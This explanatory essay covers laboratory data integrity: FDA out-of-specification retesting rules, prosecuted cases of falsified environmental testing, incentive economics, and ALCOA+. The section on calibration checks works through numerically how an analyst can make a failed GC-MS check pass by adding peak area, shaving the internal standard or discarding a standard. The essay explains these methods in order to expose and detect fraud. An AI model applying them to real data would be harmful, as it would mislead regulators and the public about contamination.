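Before the 1990s many drug laboratories retested almost automatically after a failure. Their statistical argument for doing so assumed that the batch was good, which the test was supposed to determine. BioPharm International explains that if a company sets its limits to cover 95 percent of results from good product, a good batch will fail 5 percent of the time by chance. A second test will probably clear it. False failures are a reasonable worry, since a laboratory that runs 20 such tests on good product has a 64 percent chance of at least one.

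Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey decided *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), a case the US government brought over the generic-drug maker's manufacturing and testing. RAPS summarises the decision as requiring a company to investigate an out-of-specification (OOS) result before it retests. Wolin also objected to averaging passing and failing results into a pass without explaining the failures. The FDA cites the case for the rule that a laboratory should not use an outlier test to invalidate a chemical assay. Finding that a number is statistically unusual does not show that the analyst made a mistake.

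The FDA soon added the ruling's principles to its guide for laboratory inspectors, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. The FDA issued guidance on out-of-specification (OOS) results in 2006 and revised it in 2022, making minor edits and clarifying the passages on outliers and averages.

Some people in the industry thought the principles too strict. According to Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*, Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, warned that companies might give up optional tests for fear that inspectors would misread the results. His concern was reasonable, because a company that tests only as often as the law requires will have fewer failures to explain than one that tests more often. But the FDA does not require a company to reject a batch after every initial failure. The company has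 to investigate the failure and keep the result, which is still a burden but a smaller one than rejecting the batch.

### When a retest is legitimate

A laboratory may retest when it has a specific reason to doubt the first measurement, and that reason determines what it should repeat. If the supervisor suspects a brief instrument fault, the analyst can inject the same solution again. If the supervisor suspects a dilution error, the analyst should test another portion of the original sample. The FDA often wants a second, equally qualified analyst to do the retest. Collecting a new sample from the batch is a bigger step, appropriate mainly when the investigation finds that the first sample did not represent the batch.

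If the investigation identifies a laboratory error, the retest replaces the first result, although the original data stay in the record. If it finds no error, the FDA sees "no scientific basis" for preferring a passing retest. The laboratory must then report every result and consider them all when deciding whether to release the batch.

An analyst who notices an error during a test, such as spilling part of a solution, should record it and stop. The FDA tells analysts not to finish an analysis that they already expect to invalidate. Otherwise, an analyst could wait for the result and report the spill only if the batch failed. Even if every reported spill were real, the laboratory would be discarding only failing results.

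A laboratory has to fix the number of retests and the rule for judging them before anyone sees a result. In an example from the FDA, a batch with limits of 90.0 to 110.0 percent first gives 89.5, and seven retests then give between 98.8 and 99.1. The investigators find no error in the laboratory and no problem in production, and the other tests of the batch agree with the retests. The FDA accepts that the company's quality unit, the department that approves or rejects batches, might release it. In *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion*, the statistician Torbeck takes the same ratio, seven passes out of eight, from the Barr case as a criterion and concludes that it "may be as good as any".

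The rule for passing a batch matters more than the number of retests. Suppose the laboratory makes up to seven independent retests of the earlier batch, which contains 94.0 percent against a limit of 95.0. If it stops at the first pass, the batch gets through 70 percent of the time. If all seven retests must pass, the chance falls to about 2.5 in a million, while a good batch at 97.0 percent still gets through 85 percent of the time. If the retests share most of their error, as in the table, the bad batch's chance of passing all seven rises to about 2 percent, which is one reason to use a second analyst and fresh solutions.

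A laboratory that sets its retesting rule after seeing the results can choose the rule that gives the answer it wants. The FDA therefore asks for a written maximum number of retests, set in advance, and a point at which testing ends. If the results are still unsatisfactory at that point, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. An AI lab agent that can rerun an analysis at almost no cost would need the same limit.

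### Trial injections in 2026

The FDA inspected Ava Inc., a drug manufacturer in Illinois, in October 2025 and described its findings in *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026). An analyst made a trial injection of a topical solution sample, and the result was above the limit. The analyst made a second trial injection, then repeated the test from a different vial position and got a result within the limits, which the company reported. Nobody investigated the out-of-specification results, and the notebook had no record of how those samples were prepared. In another test, both the trial and the repeat passed, and the company reported the more favourable result.

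Laboratories also still look for reasons to void a result after a sample fails. *What FDA Inspectors Want From Your OOS File*, by the consultant Aldo Xhango in Pharmaceutical Online, describes another 2026 letter, this one to a South Korean company that had found an unknown impurity in a sample. The company prepared a second sample in glassware marked for disposal, to mimic the first. The second sample passed, and the company used that pass to invalidate the first result. If dirty glassware had caused the impurity, the second sample should have failed too, so the experiment counted against the company's explanation.

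Ava said that its trial injections were meant to check the system's condition, and blamed the operator for breaking company procedure by not recording one. But under its written procedure for gas chromatography, staff had to make a trial injection before each sequence, "only for information purposes", and were not to process it as raw data. Ava had dropped the requirement from its liquid chromatography procedure in 2022, but the analysts kept making trial injections.

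## Falsifying calibration and quality-control checks

Ava Inc. said it made its trial injections to check that its system was ready. Every laboratory has to check its instruments, and a dishonest analyst can falsify those checks too. One falsified check can keep a faulty instrument running for a whole shift, without anyone altering a client's sample.

### Tuning, calibrating and checking the instrument

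Laboratories commonly measure benzene and similar compounds in groundwater with a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. As each compound leaves the chromatograph, the spectrometer breaks its molecules into charged fragments by bombarding them with electrons, then sorts the fragments by mass. Each compound breaks up in its own way, so the pattern of fragments helps to identify it. The analyst calculates the amount of the compound from the peak of one chosen fragment.

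EPA's *Method 8260D* (2018) covers more than 100 compounds of this kind. The analyst first tunes the spectrometer so that it sorts and measures the fragments correctly. To test the tune, the analyst usually injects a reference compound, 4-bromofluorobenzene, and compares the relative abundances of its fragments with a published list. For example, when hydrogen carries the sample through the column, the fragment at mass 96 should be 5 to 15 percent as abundant as the one at mass 95. Calibration can't start until the tune passes, and an analyst who retunes the instrument later should recalibrate it.

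For the initial calibration, the analyst runs standards at five or more concentrations. Each also contains a known amount of an internal standard. The software then calculates a response factor (RF) for each compound at each concentration:

RF = (As × Cis) ÷ (Ais × Cs)

Here As and Cs are the compound's peak area and concentration, and Ais and Cis are those of the internal standard. An RF of 1.00 means the instrument responds equally to equal amounts of the two. If the RFs at the different concentrations have a relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 20 percent or less, the laboratory can use the mean RF to calculate sample results.

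After that, the analyst does not recalibrate every day but runs a calibration check at the start of each 12-hour period.

| Step | When | EPA's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tune test | Before the initial calibration | Fragment sizes within the published ranges |
| Initial calibration | After the tune passes | RFs vary by 20% or less |
| Standard from a second source | Before any samples | 70 to 130% of the expected value |
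| Calibration check | Every 12 hours | Within 20% of the expected value |
| Blank | After each calibration check | Generally below half the lowest concentration the laboratory can reliably measure |
| Internal standard | Every injection | Between half and twice its earlier response |

The second-source standard and the calibration check catch different errors. The calibration check is made from the same source solution as the original standards, so if the supplier mislabelled that solution, the check will still match the faulty calibration. A second-source standard, which comes from another manufacturer or an independently prepared batch, should expose the error.

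EPA expects some compounds to fail the calibration check because the check covers so many. If more than a fifth fail, the laboratory has to correct the problem before it runs samples. Otherwise it can run them but has to mark its results for the failed compounds as estimates. It doesn't need to mark a compound that reads high in the check and isn't detected in the samples, since an oversensitive instrument is unlikely to have missed it. The analyst therefore has an honest way to report results after many failures, though clients may not like paying for estimates.

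Laboratories following this method used to test the spectrometer's tune every day. In its response to public comments on the new version, EPA (2018) agreed that they could stop, because the calibration check would show if the spectrometer was badly tuned. That makes sense in an honest laboratory, but it means that an analyst who falsifies the calibration check may now hide a bad tune as well.

### Adding area to a failed check

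Suppose a compound had a mean RF of 1.00 in the initial calibration. Today's check standard contains 50 micrograms per litre of the compound and the same concentration of the internal standard. The internal standard gives a peak area of 200,000, but the compound gives only 148,000. The RF is 0.74, which is 26 percent below the initial mean, so the check fails.

The analyst now enhances the compound's peak by lowering its baseline. This adds 14,000 units of area, or about 9 percent, and brings the total to 162,000. The RF rises to 0.81, only 19 percent low, so the check passes.

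The next vial holds a client's groundwater, with 10 micrograms of the compound per litre. The instrument responds to it as weakly as it did to the check, so the peak area is 29,600. To get the concentration, the software rearranges the formula and uses the mean RF from the initial calibration:

concentration = (29,600 × 50) ÷ (200,000 × 1.00) = 7.4 micrograms per litre

If the analyst had recalibrated, the software would have divided by 0.74 instead of 1.00 and reported the correct 10.0. The extra 14,000 units affected the client's result only by letting the analyst keep using a calibration that no longer fitted the instrument. They do not appear in the client's calculation.

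The analyst has not altered the client's vial or its chromatogram. A reviewer could reintegrate every sample peak from that shift and find them all correct, even though every result for this compound is 26 percent low. Duplicate samples will agree because they share the error. One of EPA's example temperature programmes takes about 28 minutes, so an instrument can run around 20 samples before the next check is due.

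The size of the error depends on how far the instrument has drifted, not on how much area the analyst adds. Even without falsification, a check that reads 0.80 allows results to be 20 percent low. Falsification removes that limit, as the table shows for larger drifts.

| True RF (mean was 1.00) | Area the analyst must add to reach 0.80 | Result reported for 10 µg per litre | True concentration that reads as 5 µg per litre |
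|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | None | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.74 | 8% | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.60 | 33% | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

In the last row, water with twice the federal limit for benzene would appear to be just within it.

A check may also fail because the standard has changed rather than the instrument. Vinyl chloride is a gas at room temperature and escapes easily through the seal of a vial. EPA advises laboratories to replace their working standards for gases after a week unless they can show that the solution is still good. If a quarter of the vinyl chloride has escaped from the check standard, the check will read low even though the instrument is working and the sample results are right. The analyst can find out by running a fresh standard. An analyst who enhances the old one instead doesn't know whether the day's results are wrong, and neither does anyone who relies on them.

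### Getting the other checks to pass

An analyst can get the same 0.81 by shaving about 9 percent off the internal standard's peak, because its area is in the formula's denominator. This also raises the RF of every other compound measured against that internal standard. EPA recommends three internal standards for the whole method, so altering one peak could make dozens of low readings pass. The internal standard has its own limit, but a 9 percent loss is well within it.

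The tune test also gives the analyst choices. The analyst may use the fragment pattern at the top of the reference compound's peak, an average of the three strongest readings, or an average of the whole peak. The analyst may also subtract background signal, but not any part of the reference peak, because that could change the proportions of the fragments. Someone who tries each permitted combination and keeps the one that passes is testing into compliance, even though they injected the compound only once.

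An analyst can make a failed initial calibration pass by discarding a standard. Suppose six standards, from the weakest solution to the strongest, give response factors of 0.40, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.00 and 1.00. Their relative standard deviation is 27 percent, so the calibration fails. Without the weakest standard, it falls to 4 percent. EPA allows a laboratory to narrow its calibration range this way, but the laboratory must then raise its reporting limit, the lowest concentration that it reports as a reliable measurement. If it keeps the old limit, a sample containing 0.5 micrograms per litre, the concentration of the discarded standard, will measure as 0.2.

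A laboratory can also fit a different kind of curve to its standards. EPA permits several kinds, but considers it inappropriate to switch curves after finalising the calibration just to make a particular sample or check pass.

Checks that share materials give less protection than the same number of independent checks. Each batch of samples includes a control sample, which is clean water with known amounts of the compounds added. If the laboratory prepares the control sample the same way as the calibration check, EPA allows one standard to serve as both. An analyst who falsifies that one measurement can then show a reviewer two passing checks.

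### The Intertek indictments

The best-known prosecution over falsified calibrations concerned Intertek Testing Services Environmental Laboratories in Richardson, Texas. In September 2000 the government announced the indictment of 13 former employees. Prosecutors accused them of altering data to make instruments appear to be within quality-control limits when they were not, according to CBS News' *Toxic Tests Faked, Feds Say*. Paul Coggins, the US attorney for the district, said that thousands of reports were false and that the laboratory knew this because it had not calibrated its machines properly.

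The defendants included managers, supervisors and analysts. The most senior was Martin Jeffus, a former vice president, who faced 30 counts and up to 155 years in prison, according to an Environment News Service report preserved on MapCruzin as *ITS Laboratory Falsified Test Results at Thousands of Superfund Sites*. In the report, Coggins said that staff had described the falsifications as routine, and that nobody could rely on any of the laboratory's data. PRI's *Lab fraud* (2000) noted that the defendants denied the charges. Government agencies and private companies had used the laboratory's results to make decisions about leaking underground fuel tanks and Superfund sites, which are heavily contaminated sites the federal government has selected for cleanup.

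Bensman (2001), in *8 Acquitted in Lab Fraud Case*, reported that officials said the laboratory handled as many as 250,000 samples from 59,000 pollution sites between 1994 and 1997. It billed its clients $35.7 million for the work. These figures cover all of the laboratory's work in that period, not just the falsified tests. The 59,000 may also be a count of projects, as the Environment News Service called them, and a single site can generate many projects. Nash (2000), in *Environmental Sampling Tests Are Falsified*, reported an official estimate of no more than 1,000 affected sites.

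Intertek said it had found the irregularities through its own quality controls and reported them to EPA in January 1998. It sought legal protection under the agency's voluntary disclosure programme, but EPA refused. The company closed the laboratory that year. Its chief executive called the employees' conduct unacceptable but said EPA agreed that the tests "were not substantially in error". Coggins said retesting had found no immediate danger to public health, although new buildings and paving had made some sites hard to test again.

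By the time of the verdict, company officials were arguing that nobody could know whether any of the tests were wrong. This argument is hard to reconcile with the chief executive's earlier assurance, but it is closer to what a missing calibration check implies. Without the check, a reported 7.4 could be correct or the true value could be 10, so the laboratory's clients did not get the reliable measurements they had paid for.

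They also faced the cost of retesting. An EPA spokesperson told Nash that retesting might be needed wherever a decision had relied only on Intertek's data, and warned that a company found breaking environmental rules could not use bad data from its laboratory as an excuse. More than a year later, according to Bensman, the government was still paying to recheck sites and expected to continue indefinitely.

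### Guilty pleas, acquittals and a settlement

Five of the 13 employees and the company pleaded guilty before trial, and the company agreed to pay a $9 million fine. EPA and Texas officials said the pleas were for falsifying laboratory reports. Defence lawyers said four of the five employees had pleaded guilty to offences equivalent to misdemeanours.

The other eight, including Jeffus, went on trial in federal court in Dallas. After six weeks, on 20 November 2001, the jury acquitted them of all 77 charges.

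Bensman asked both sides to explain the verdict. The lead prosecutor said he was disappointed but little else. EPA officials suggested the jurors might not have fully understood the technology. Barbara Foreman, who chaired the state and federal task force behind the investigation, thought the jurors might have been unwilling to see an environmental crime where there was no obvious pollution. She still believed the case had been strong.

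Defence lawyers said there had been no case to prove. They called only one witness, who testified for about 15 minutes on a minor point. One lawyer said they did so because the government had not begun to prove its charges, and another called the investigation "bungled". Some of the accused thought politics had driven the prosecution and prosecutors had no hard evidence tying individuals to deliberate fraud. A defence lawyer also said the government had ignored the company's requests to let it sort out irregularities that were not deliberate crimes.

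The jurors all declined to be interviewed, so none of them has confirmed either explanation. The short defence shows that the lawyers were confident, but not what persuaded the jury. The verdict means the government failed to prove its charges against those eight people. It doesn't cancel the other guilty pleas, and it doesn't make the laboratory's data reliable, as the head of EPA's criminal investigations unit in Dallas pointed out.

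Bensman's article is available on the website of a defence law firm that shares a name with Mick Mickelsen, one of the lawyers he quotes. The firm had an obvious reason to keep a report of an acquittal, but the article covers the government's side at some length, and its main figures match coverage from the time of the indictments. The company's plea has some separate support from FastDOL, a website that compiles government records on employers. It lists a guilty plea by Intertek, dated 8 February 2002, with payments of $9.0 million, and takes the entry from the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a University of Virginia database. The date is after the trial and may be when the court entered its judgment.

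Intertek then paid $8.7 million to settle civil claims under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly billing the government on false grounds. The Department of Justice's *Environmental Testing Company to Pay U.S. Nearly $9 Million to Settle Claims* (2002) announced the settlement that March. The claims covered work for the Army Corps of Engineers, the Air Force, the Navy and EPA. The settlement was separate from the fine, which was a similar amount. Together they came to $17.7 million, about half of what the laboratory had billed for the tests.

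The civil claim depended on whether the laboratory had tested the samples as its contracts required. A laboratory that agrees to follow a method, departs from it and conceals the departure is charging for work it did not do, even if it breaks no cleanup law. Company officials had argued that none of the irregularities broke those laws, and they may have been right, since EPA describes *Method 8260D* and its companion methods as guidance except where a regulation requires them.

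### Andrew Ecklund

The conviction of Andrew Ecklund, who tested samples for hazardous substances at an environmental laboratory in northeast Ohio, is a clearer example on a much smaller scale. In November 2020 he pleaded guilty to nine federal counts of wire fraud, which is fraud using electronic communications. On nine occasions between January 2012 and July 2015, he had manipulated the tune and calibration of his instruments so that failed quality checks appeared to pass, according to the Department of Justice's *Environmental lab analyst enters guilty plea to falsifying test results charge*. He therefore did not have to stop the instruments for repair or retest the samples.

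The laboratory's reports to its customers named the analyst and described any departures from the method or its quality controls, but Ecklund left out the failures and what he had done to hide them. The customers had no reason to question the results, which the Department of Justice described as invalid.

Prosecutors had originally alleged a shorter period, with falsifications on numerous occasions between 15 December 2014 and 25 February 2015 (Department of Justice, *Tallmadge Chemist Charged With Falsifying Test Results*, 2019). Nine falsifications in ten weeks would be almost one a week, but over three and a half years they would be occasional. Prosecutors don't necessarily charge every act, though, and a single false calibration can affect many samples, so the number of counts is weak evidence of how many results were unreliable.

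In March 2021 a court sentenced Ecklund to two years of probation, a $2,500 fine and $1,547 in restitution (Department of Justice, *Environmental Crimes Bulletin March 2021*, 2021). EPA (2021) called calibration and tuning the foundation of the quality-control process and said Ecklund's failure to do them properly had made the measurements unreliable.

Neither agency explained how he manipulated the checks. He might have altered peaks, picked a favourable reading from the tune test or done something else. His plea establishes that he acted deliberately, whereas no court found that the eight Intertek employees did. More recently, EPA found that analysts at ALS Houston had altered measurements of groundwater from the site of a train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, according to the Tampa Free Press article *EPA Busts Lab For Falsifying Water Chemical Data From Ohio Train Disaster*.

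### Accutest and the skipped steps

A calibrated instrument can still give a wrong result if the analyst prepares the sample badly. In 2015 Accutest, an environmental testing company based in New Jersey, agreed to pay $3 million to settle allegations that it had not followed EPA methods for some soil and water samples between 2011 and 2013. The Department of Justice's *Civil Settlement Reached With Environmental Testing Company Over Claims That Testing Procedures* lists the alleged shortcuts, most of them before the samples reached an instrument.

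The work concerned semi-volatile compounds, which evaporate less readily than benzene. To extract them from water, an analyst typically shakes the sample with a solvent, waits for the two liquids to separate, draws off the solvent and repeats. The government alleged that Accutest's staff did not shake wastewater samples the required number of times or wait long enough between shakes. If each round removes 70 percent of the contaminant left in the water, three rounds recover 97 percent, two recover 91 percent and one recovers 70 percent. After too few rounds, the instrument will measure the extract correctly, but the extract will contain too little of the contaminant.

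Spiking a sample with a known amount of a compound before the extraction should reveal an incomplete extraction, because the recovery will be low. The government alleged that Accutest did not spike its samples properly, which could have undermined the one check on whether the extraction had worked. The government did not say publicly what the staff had done wrong. A laboratory could defeat the check by adding the spike after the extraction, because none of the added compound could then be left behind in the water.

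The government also alleged that Accutest had altered the settings on its gas chromatograph–mass spectrometers and disregarded calibration protocols. The company agreed to notify clients whose results might have been affected. Because the case ended in a settlement, no trial tested the allegations. If they were true, some of the shortcuts would be much harder to detect afterwards than an altered peak, because a stored chromatogram preserves the signal from a calibration check but not a record of how many times someone shook a flask.

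## Why analysts and laboratories cheat

An analyst who fakes a calibration check usually gains time, and money only indirectly. Andrew Ecklund, for example, increased his productivity by avoiding repairs and retests, according to the Department of Justice. The department mentioned no bonus or quota, so it is unclear whether he gained anything beyond an easier shift.

Cheating can save an analyst hours. Lowering a baseline takes a few seconds, while recalibrating a drifted instrument under EPA's method for benzene takes at least seven injections, counting the second-source standard and the blank. At about half an hour each, the injections take three and a half hours, on top of the repair. Samples already run on the faulty instrument may need testing again, and some may be past their holding time by then.

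A whole company can cheat for the same reason. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Fraud Controls for EPA's Contract Laboratory Program Are Adequate* (2017) describes a laboratory that falsified tests for pesticide residues in food. It did so to save the time and money of repeating tests that had failed calibration or quality-control requirements. A court sentenced the laboratory's president to 48 months in prison and fined the company $15.4 million.

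### What the official reviews blamed

Tinsley's 1999 memorandum named three conditions that may allow laboratory fraud: weak oversight of data, a shrinking market and uniform quality requirements.

EPA gave its inspectors little guidance on recognising fraud. The agency had last trained its Good Laboratory Practice inspectors to detect fraud in 1993, and the inspection manuals for that programme and the hazardous-waste programme did not specifically cover fraud. One of EPA's main contractors complained that many auditors obviously lacked experience of environmental laboratories.

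Meanwhile, the laboratories were competing for less work. An industry representative valued the market at $1.2 to $1.4 billion in 1991 and about $1 billion by the time of the memorandum. The number of laboratories had fallen from 1,200 to fewer than 900. Laboratories fought bidding wars, and one laboratory official said he had lost money to competitors who bid less than his own direct costs. A laboratory that wins work at such a price has to process samples quickly to make any profit.

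One complaint was that contracts often demanded the same quality checks regardless of how the customer would use the data. Eastman Chemical told EPA that data should be good enough for its intended use, not the best obtainable. A laboratory that considers a check pointless may skip it to save money.

Tinsley's staff collected these explanations from agency officials, contractors and laboratory owners, and did not audit EPA's controls. The owners had an interest in blaming low prices and strict contracts. Low prices also can't explain why only some laboratories cheated, since they all faced the same market.

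The 2017 report covers a narrower group, the private laboratories that EPA hires to analyse samples from Superfund sites. It uses the fraud triangle, a standard auditing model that attributes fraud to pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. Pressure gives someone a motive. Opportunity comes from missing or ineffective controls, or from managers who can override them. Rationalisation is how the person justifies a dishonest act. The three conditions from 1999 fit this model well. Falling prices create pressure, weak oversight creates opportunity, and a check that seems pointless is easier to justify skipping.

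The inspectors general thought these laboratories were potentially at high risk of fraud because their profits depended on the volume of analyses. But EPA had done little to find out why people committed the frauds it investigated. Neither of its two investigative offices had to explain to the rest of the agency how or why a fraud had happened, and the criminal investigators said analysing cases afterwards was not their focus. There were also few cases to learn from. From 2010 to 2016 the Inspector General's investigators opened 21 laboratory fraud cases out of 1,905, and the criminal investigators 25 out of 1,883, with some overlap. Only one concerned a laboratory in the Superfund programme, though it led EPA to recall data from 237 sites. We can't tell from these counts whether laboratory fraud is rare or investigators seldom find it.

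### Paying for the part of the job that is easy to count

Economists explain more exactly how pay can encourage bad work. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) hires another (the agent, here a person or a firm) whose efforts it can't fully observe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which some parts are easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a teacher in South Carolina who improved her performance rating by giving her students the answers to a statewide test.

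Suppose an analyst divides attention between running samples, t₁, and making sure the results are right, t₂. The employer observes an imperfect measure of each, x₁ and x₂, and pays a wage

w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed salary and α₁ and α₂ are the rates of pay for measured performance. If the analyst finds both tasks equally tiring, the cost of the effort, C, depends only on the total. When each measure equals the effort plus a random error, the analyst chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

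α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An extra hour takes the same effort from the analyst in either task, so the analyst gives all their attention to the task with the higher rate and has reason to attend to both only if the rates are equal. If the employer can't measure care at all, it can't pay for it, and α₂, the rate for care, is effectively zero. Any positive rate for running samples then draws the analyst away from checking them.

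In a hypothetical laboratory, running a sample takes an analyst 20 minutes and checking it takes another 10. In eight hours, an analyst who does both finishes 16 samples, and one who skips the checks finishes 24. With a bonus of $5 a sample, the first analyst earns an extra $80 a day and the second $120. The employer sees output rise by half. If a reviewer has a one percent chance each day of noticing the missing checks, the penalty must cost the analyst more than $4,000 to outweigh the extra $40 a day. If closer oversight raises that chance to ten percent, a penalty of just over $400 is enough.

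Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well, provided that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. They also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and those that are hard to measure in another, with stronger incentives for the first. A laboratory can partly follow that advice by giving the final review to a separate quality unit on a fixed salary, but it can't easily separate the task of integrating peaks from the care that task requires.

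Laboratories try to measure care through calibration checks, surrogates and the other controls, but the analyst produces those measurements too. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, measured performance can depend on activities the employer doesn't want, such as manipulating accounts. If a few seconds of redrawing a baseline improves x₂ as much as four hours of repairs, a higher reward for passing checks also makes redrawing more attractive.

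The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Goodhart's law states that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a laboratory, the regularity is that instruments which pass their calibration checks usually give accurate results. Once a laboratory needs a passing check to sell a day's work, people have a reason to obtain the pass by other means. As more of them do so, a pass becomes weaker evidence that the instrument is accurate.

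### When the customer wants a passing result

Ecklund's customers were paying for valid data and didn't get it. In other cases the customer may prefer a false result. A wastewater treatment plant, for example, must show regulators that its discharges meet the limits in its permit. If the plant chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its discharges, an honest laboratory risks losing the business to one more willing to report the results the plant wants.

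North Water District Laboratory Services tested wastewater for businesses and government agencies around Houston. On 11 June 2026 its chief executive, Derek McCoy, and its director of client services, Deena Higginbotham, pleaded guilty to violating the Clean Water Act by making false statements in test reports. So did John Montgomery, the compliance coordinator at a separate company that operated water utilities for municipal boards and treatment plants.

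From February 2021 to February 2024, the three altered results so that treatment plants appeared to stay within their permits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Environmental Crimes Bulletin* (2026). Many of the false results hid excessive levels of *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates faecal contamination, and others hid ammonia and phosphorus. The defendants had created electronic "back door" systems that let them change data without leaving a standard audit trail.

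The judge had set sentencing for 3 September, and each defendant faced up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *CEO among those guilty of falsifying wastewater test results* (2026). By mid-November he had sentenced McCoy to 12 months in prison, a year of supervised release and the full $250,000 fine, according to J News Network's *Former CEO sentenced to federal prison for falsifying dozens of wastewater test* (2026), an automated news item based on the prosecutors' announcement. Kite (2026) reports the same prison term and fine in *Texas lab CEO sentenced for falsifying dozens of wastewater test results*. Higginbotham and Montgomery were still awaiting sentence.

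The prosecutors' announcements don't give a motive. McCoy was a part-owner of the laboratory, so he stood to gain from keeping its customers. The other two defendants' jobs involved dealing with customers or keeping them in compliance. This suggests the laboratory falsified results for its customers' benefit, though it doesn't prove that anyone asked for this or that the boards and plants knew.

The difference affects who is likely to catch the fraud. A customer who wants accurate data has a reason to check the laboratory's work, perhaps by sending it a disguised sample of known concentration. When the customer benefits from a false pass, the regulator is left to do the checking.

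### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Individual prosecutions can't show how much a laboratory's honesty depends on who pays it, because dishonest laboratories may differ from honest ones in many other ways. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this directly in Gujarat, India, where private auditors measured pollution from industrial plants. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system.

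The other plants carried on choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
- They had an independent technical agency revisit a random sample of plants and repeat the readings (back-checks).
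- In the second year, they paid the auditors a bonus for accuracy, as 3ie (2019), a funder of development research, explains.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the standard for particulate matter, when the true share was 59 percent. Greenstone gave those figures in a newspaper article quoted in Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing*.

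University of Chicago Urban Labs' *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* found that the new system made auditors 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. These figures imply that false passes fell from about 29 percent of readings to about 6 percent. Reported pollution levels were 50 to 70 percent higher than under the old system.

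The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The reductions came from the plants with the highest emissions, which regulators had been most likely to penalise. Nearly all laboratory controls aim only at accurate numbers, but accurate numbers can also change what a polluter does.

Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the changes very probably caused the improvement. But they introduced the changes together, so the results do not show how much central payment, the back-checks and the bonus each contributed. A laboratory that adopted only central payment might see a smaller effect. Gujarat's auditors also worked in a largely corrupt market, which left more room for improvement than a market where most reports are already honest.

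### Poor training and bad methods

Many violations may come from people who don't know how to do the work, or from methods that no one could carry out reliably, rather than from incentives to cheat. State investigators in Arizona found that untrained people had taken water samples for the city of Cottonwood and had failed to follow other testing and paperwork procedures, according to KNAU's *Cottonwood water officials outsource testing following investigation and indictment*. The city gave up its laboratory's licence.

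The direction of the errors helps to separate incompetence from dishonesty. An incompetent analyst should misplace baselines in both directions, while a dishonest one will favour the desired result. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 misplaced baselines, 16 of which helped a sample to pass. If each error were independent and equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of 16 or more helping would be only about 0.6 percent. Gujarat's readings show a similar pattern on a large scale, with more of them just below the limit than inexperience alone would produce.

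However, this test can mislead because some honest errors also skew results in one direction. A badly sealed bottle and a hurried extraction both make polluted water look cleaner. The reviewer therefore also has to look at how the staff treat results they dislike. An incompetent laboratory is likely to mishandle passing and failing samples alike, while a dishonest one will retest or reprocess mainly the failures. Concealment, such as building a way around an audit trail, is even stronger evidence of dishonesty because poor training doesn't explain it.

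In Gujarat, researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, and false passes fell by 80 percent. Those changes should have made much less difference if the auditors had lacked the skill to measure pollution. The new fee was high enough to cover proper measurements, so some auditors may previously have been unable to afford them. That would still be a problem of incentives and money, which training would not have solved.

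None of this shows what share of violations in American drug and water laboratories is deliberate, since FDA letters often don't establish intent and prosecutors choose cases where they think they can prove it. Deliberate and unintentional violations are probably both common, and one can lead to the other. Tinsley noted that as profit margins fall, laboratories find it harder to hire, train and keep qualified staff. An undertrained analyst with a poor method will see more failed checks than a skilled one, and so will more often have to choose between several hours of repairs and a few seconds of redrawing.

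## ALCOA+ and 21 CFR Part 11: what the rules require and where they failed

Regulators can make laboratories keep evidence of what each analyst did. This doesn't remove the temptation to redraw a baseline to avoid several hours of repairs, but it makes doing so riskier because a reviewer can still find the original. The two standards that drug laboratories cite most often for keeping this evidence are ALCOA+, a list of qualities that data should have, and 21 CFR Part 11, the US regulation on electronic records and signatures.

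### The nine attributes of ALCOA+

Most accounts credit Stan Woollen, an FDA official, with coining ALCOA in the early 1990s as a memory aid for inspectors and laboratory staff. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) added the four attributes that became the "plus" in a 2010 paper on electronic data from clinical trials.

| Attribute | What a laboratory might do to break it |
|---|---|
| Attributable | Two analysts share a login, so nobody can tell which of them reintegrated a peak |
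| Legible | An analyst covers a failing weight with correction fluid and writes a new one on top |
| Contemporaneous | An analyst tests a sample a month late and backdates the result |
| Original | A supervisor pastes a new heading onto a printed chromatogram and files the copy |
| Accurate | A spreadsheet with a faulty formula calculates the result |
| Complete | The laboratory runs a test six times and keeps only the sixth result |
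| Consistent | The logbook shows an instrument under repair at a time when the data files show it running |
| Enduring | An analyst writes a weight on a scrap of paper and throws it away |
| Available | The laboratory changes its software and can no longer open its old files for an inspector |

Slides from the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance (2023), a trade association, pair each of the original five attributes with a computer control. Electronic signatures make data attributable, a ban on overwriting keeps them legible, time stamps show they are contemporaneous, audit trails preserve the original, and software validation makes them accurate. The slides also list paper-era manufacturing rules that already required complete records and true copies, so ALCOA is mostly a memorable name for older requirements.

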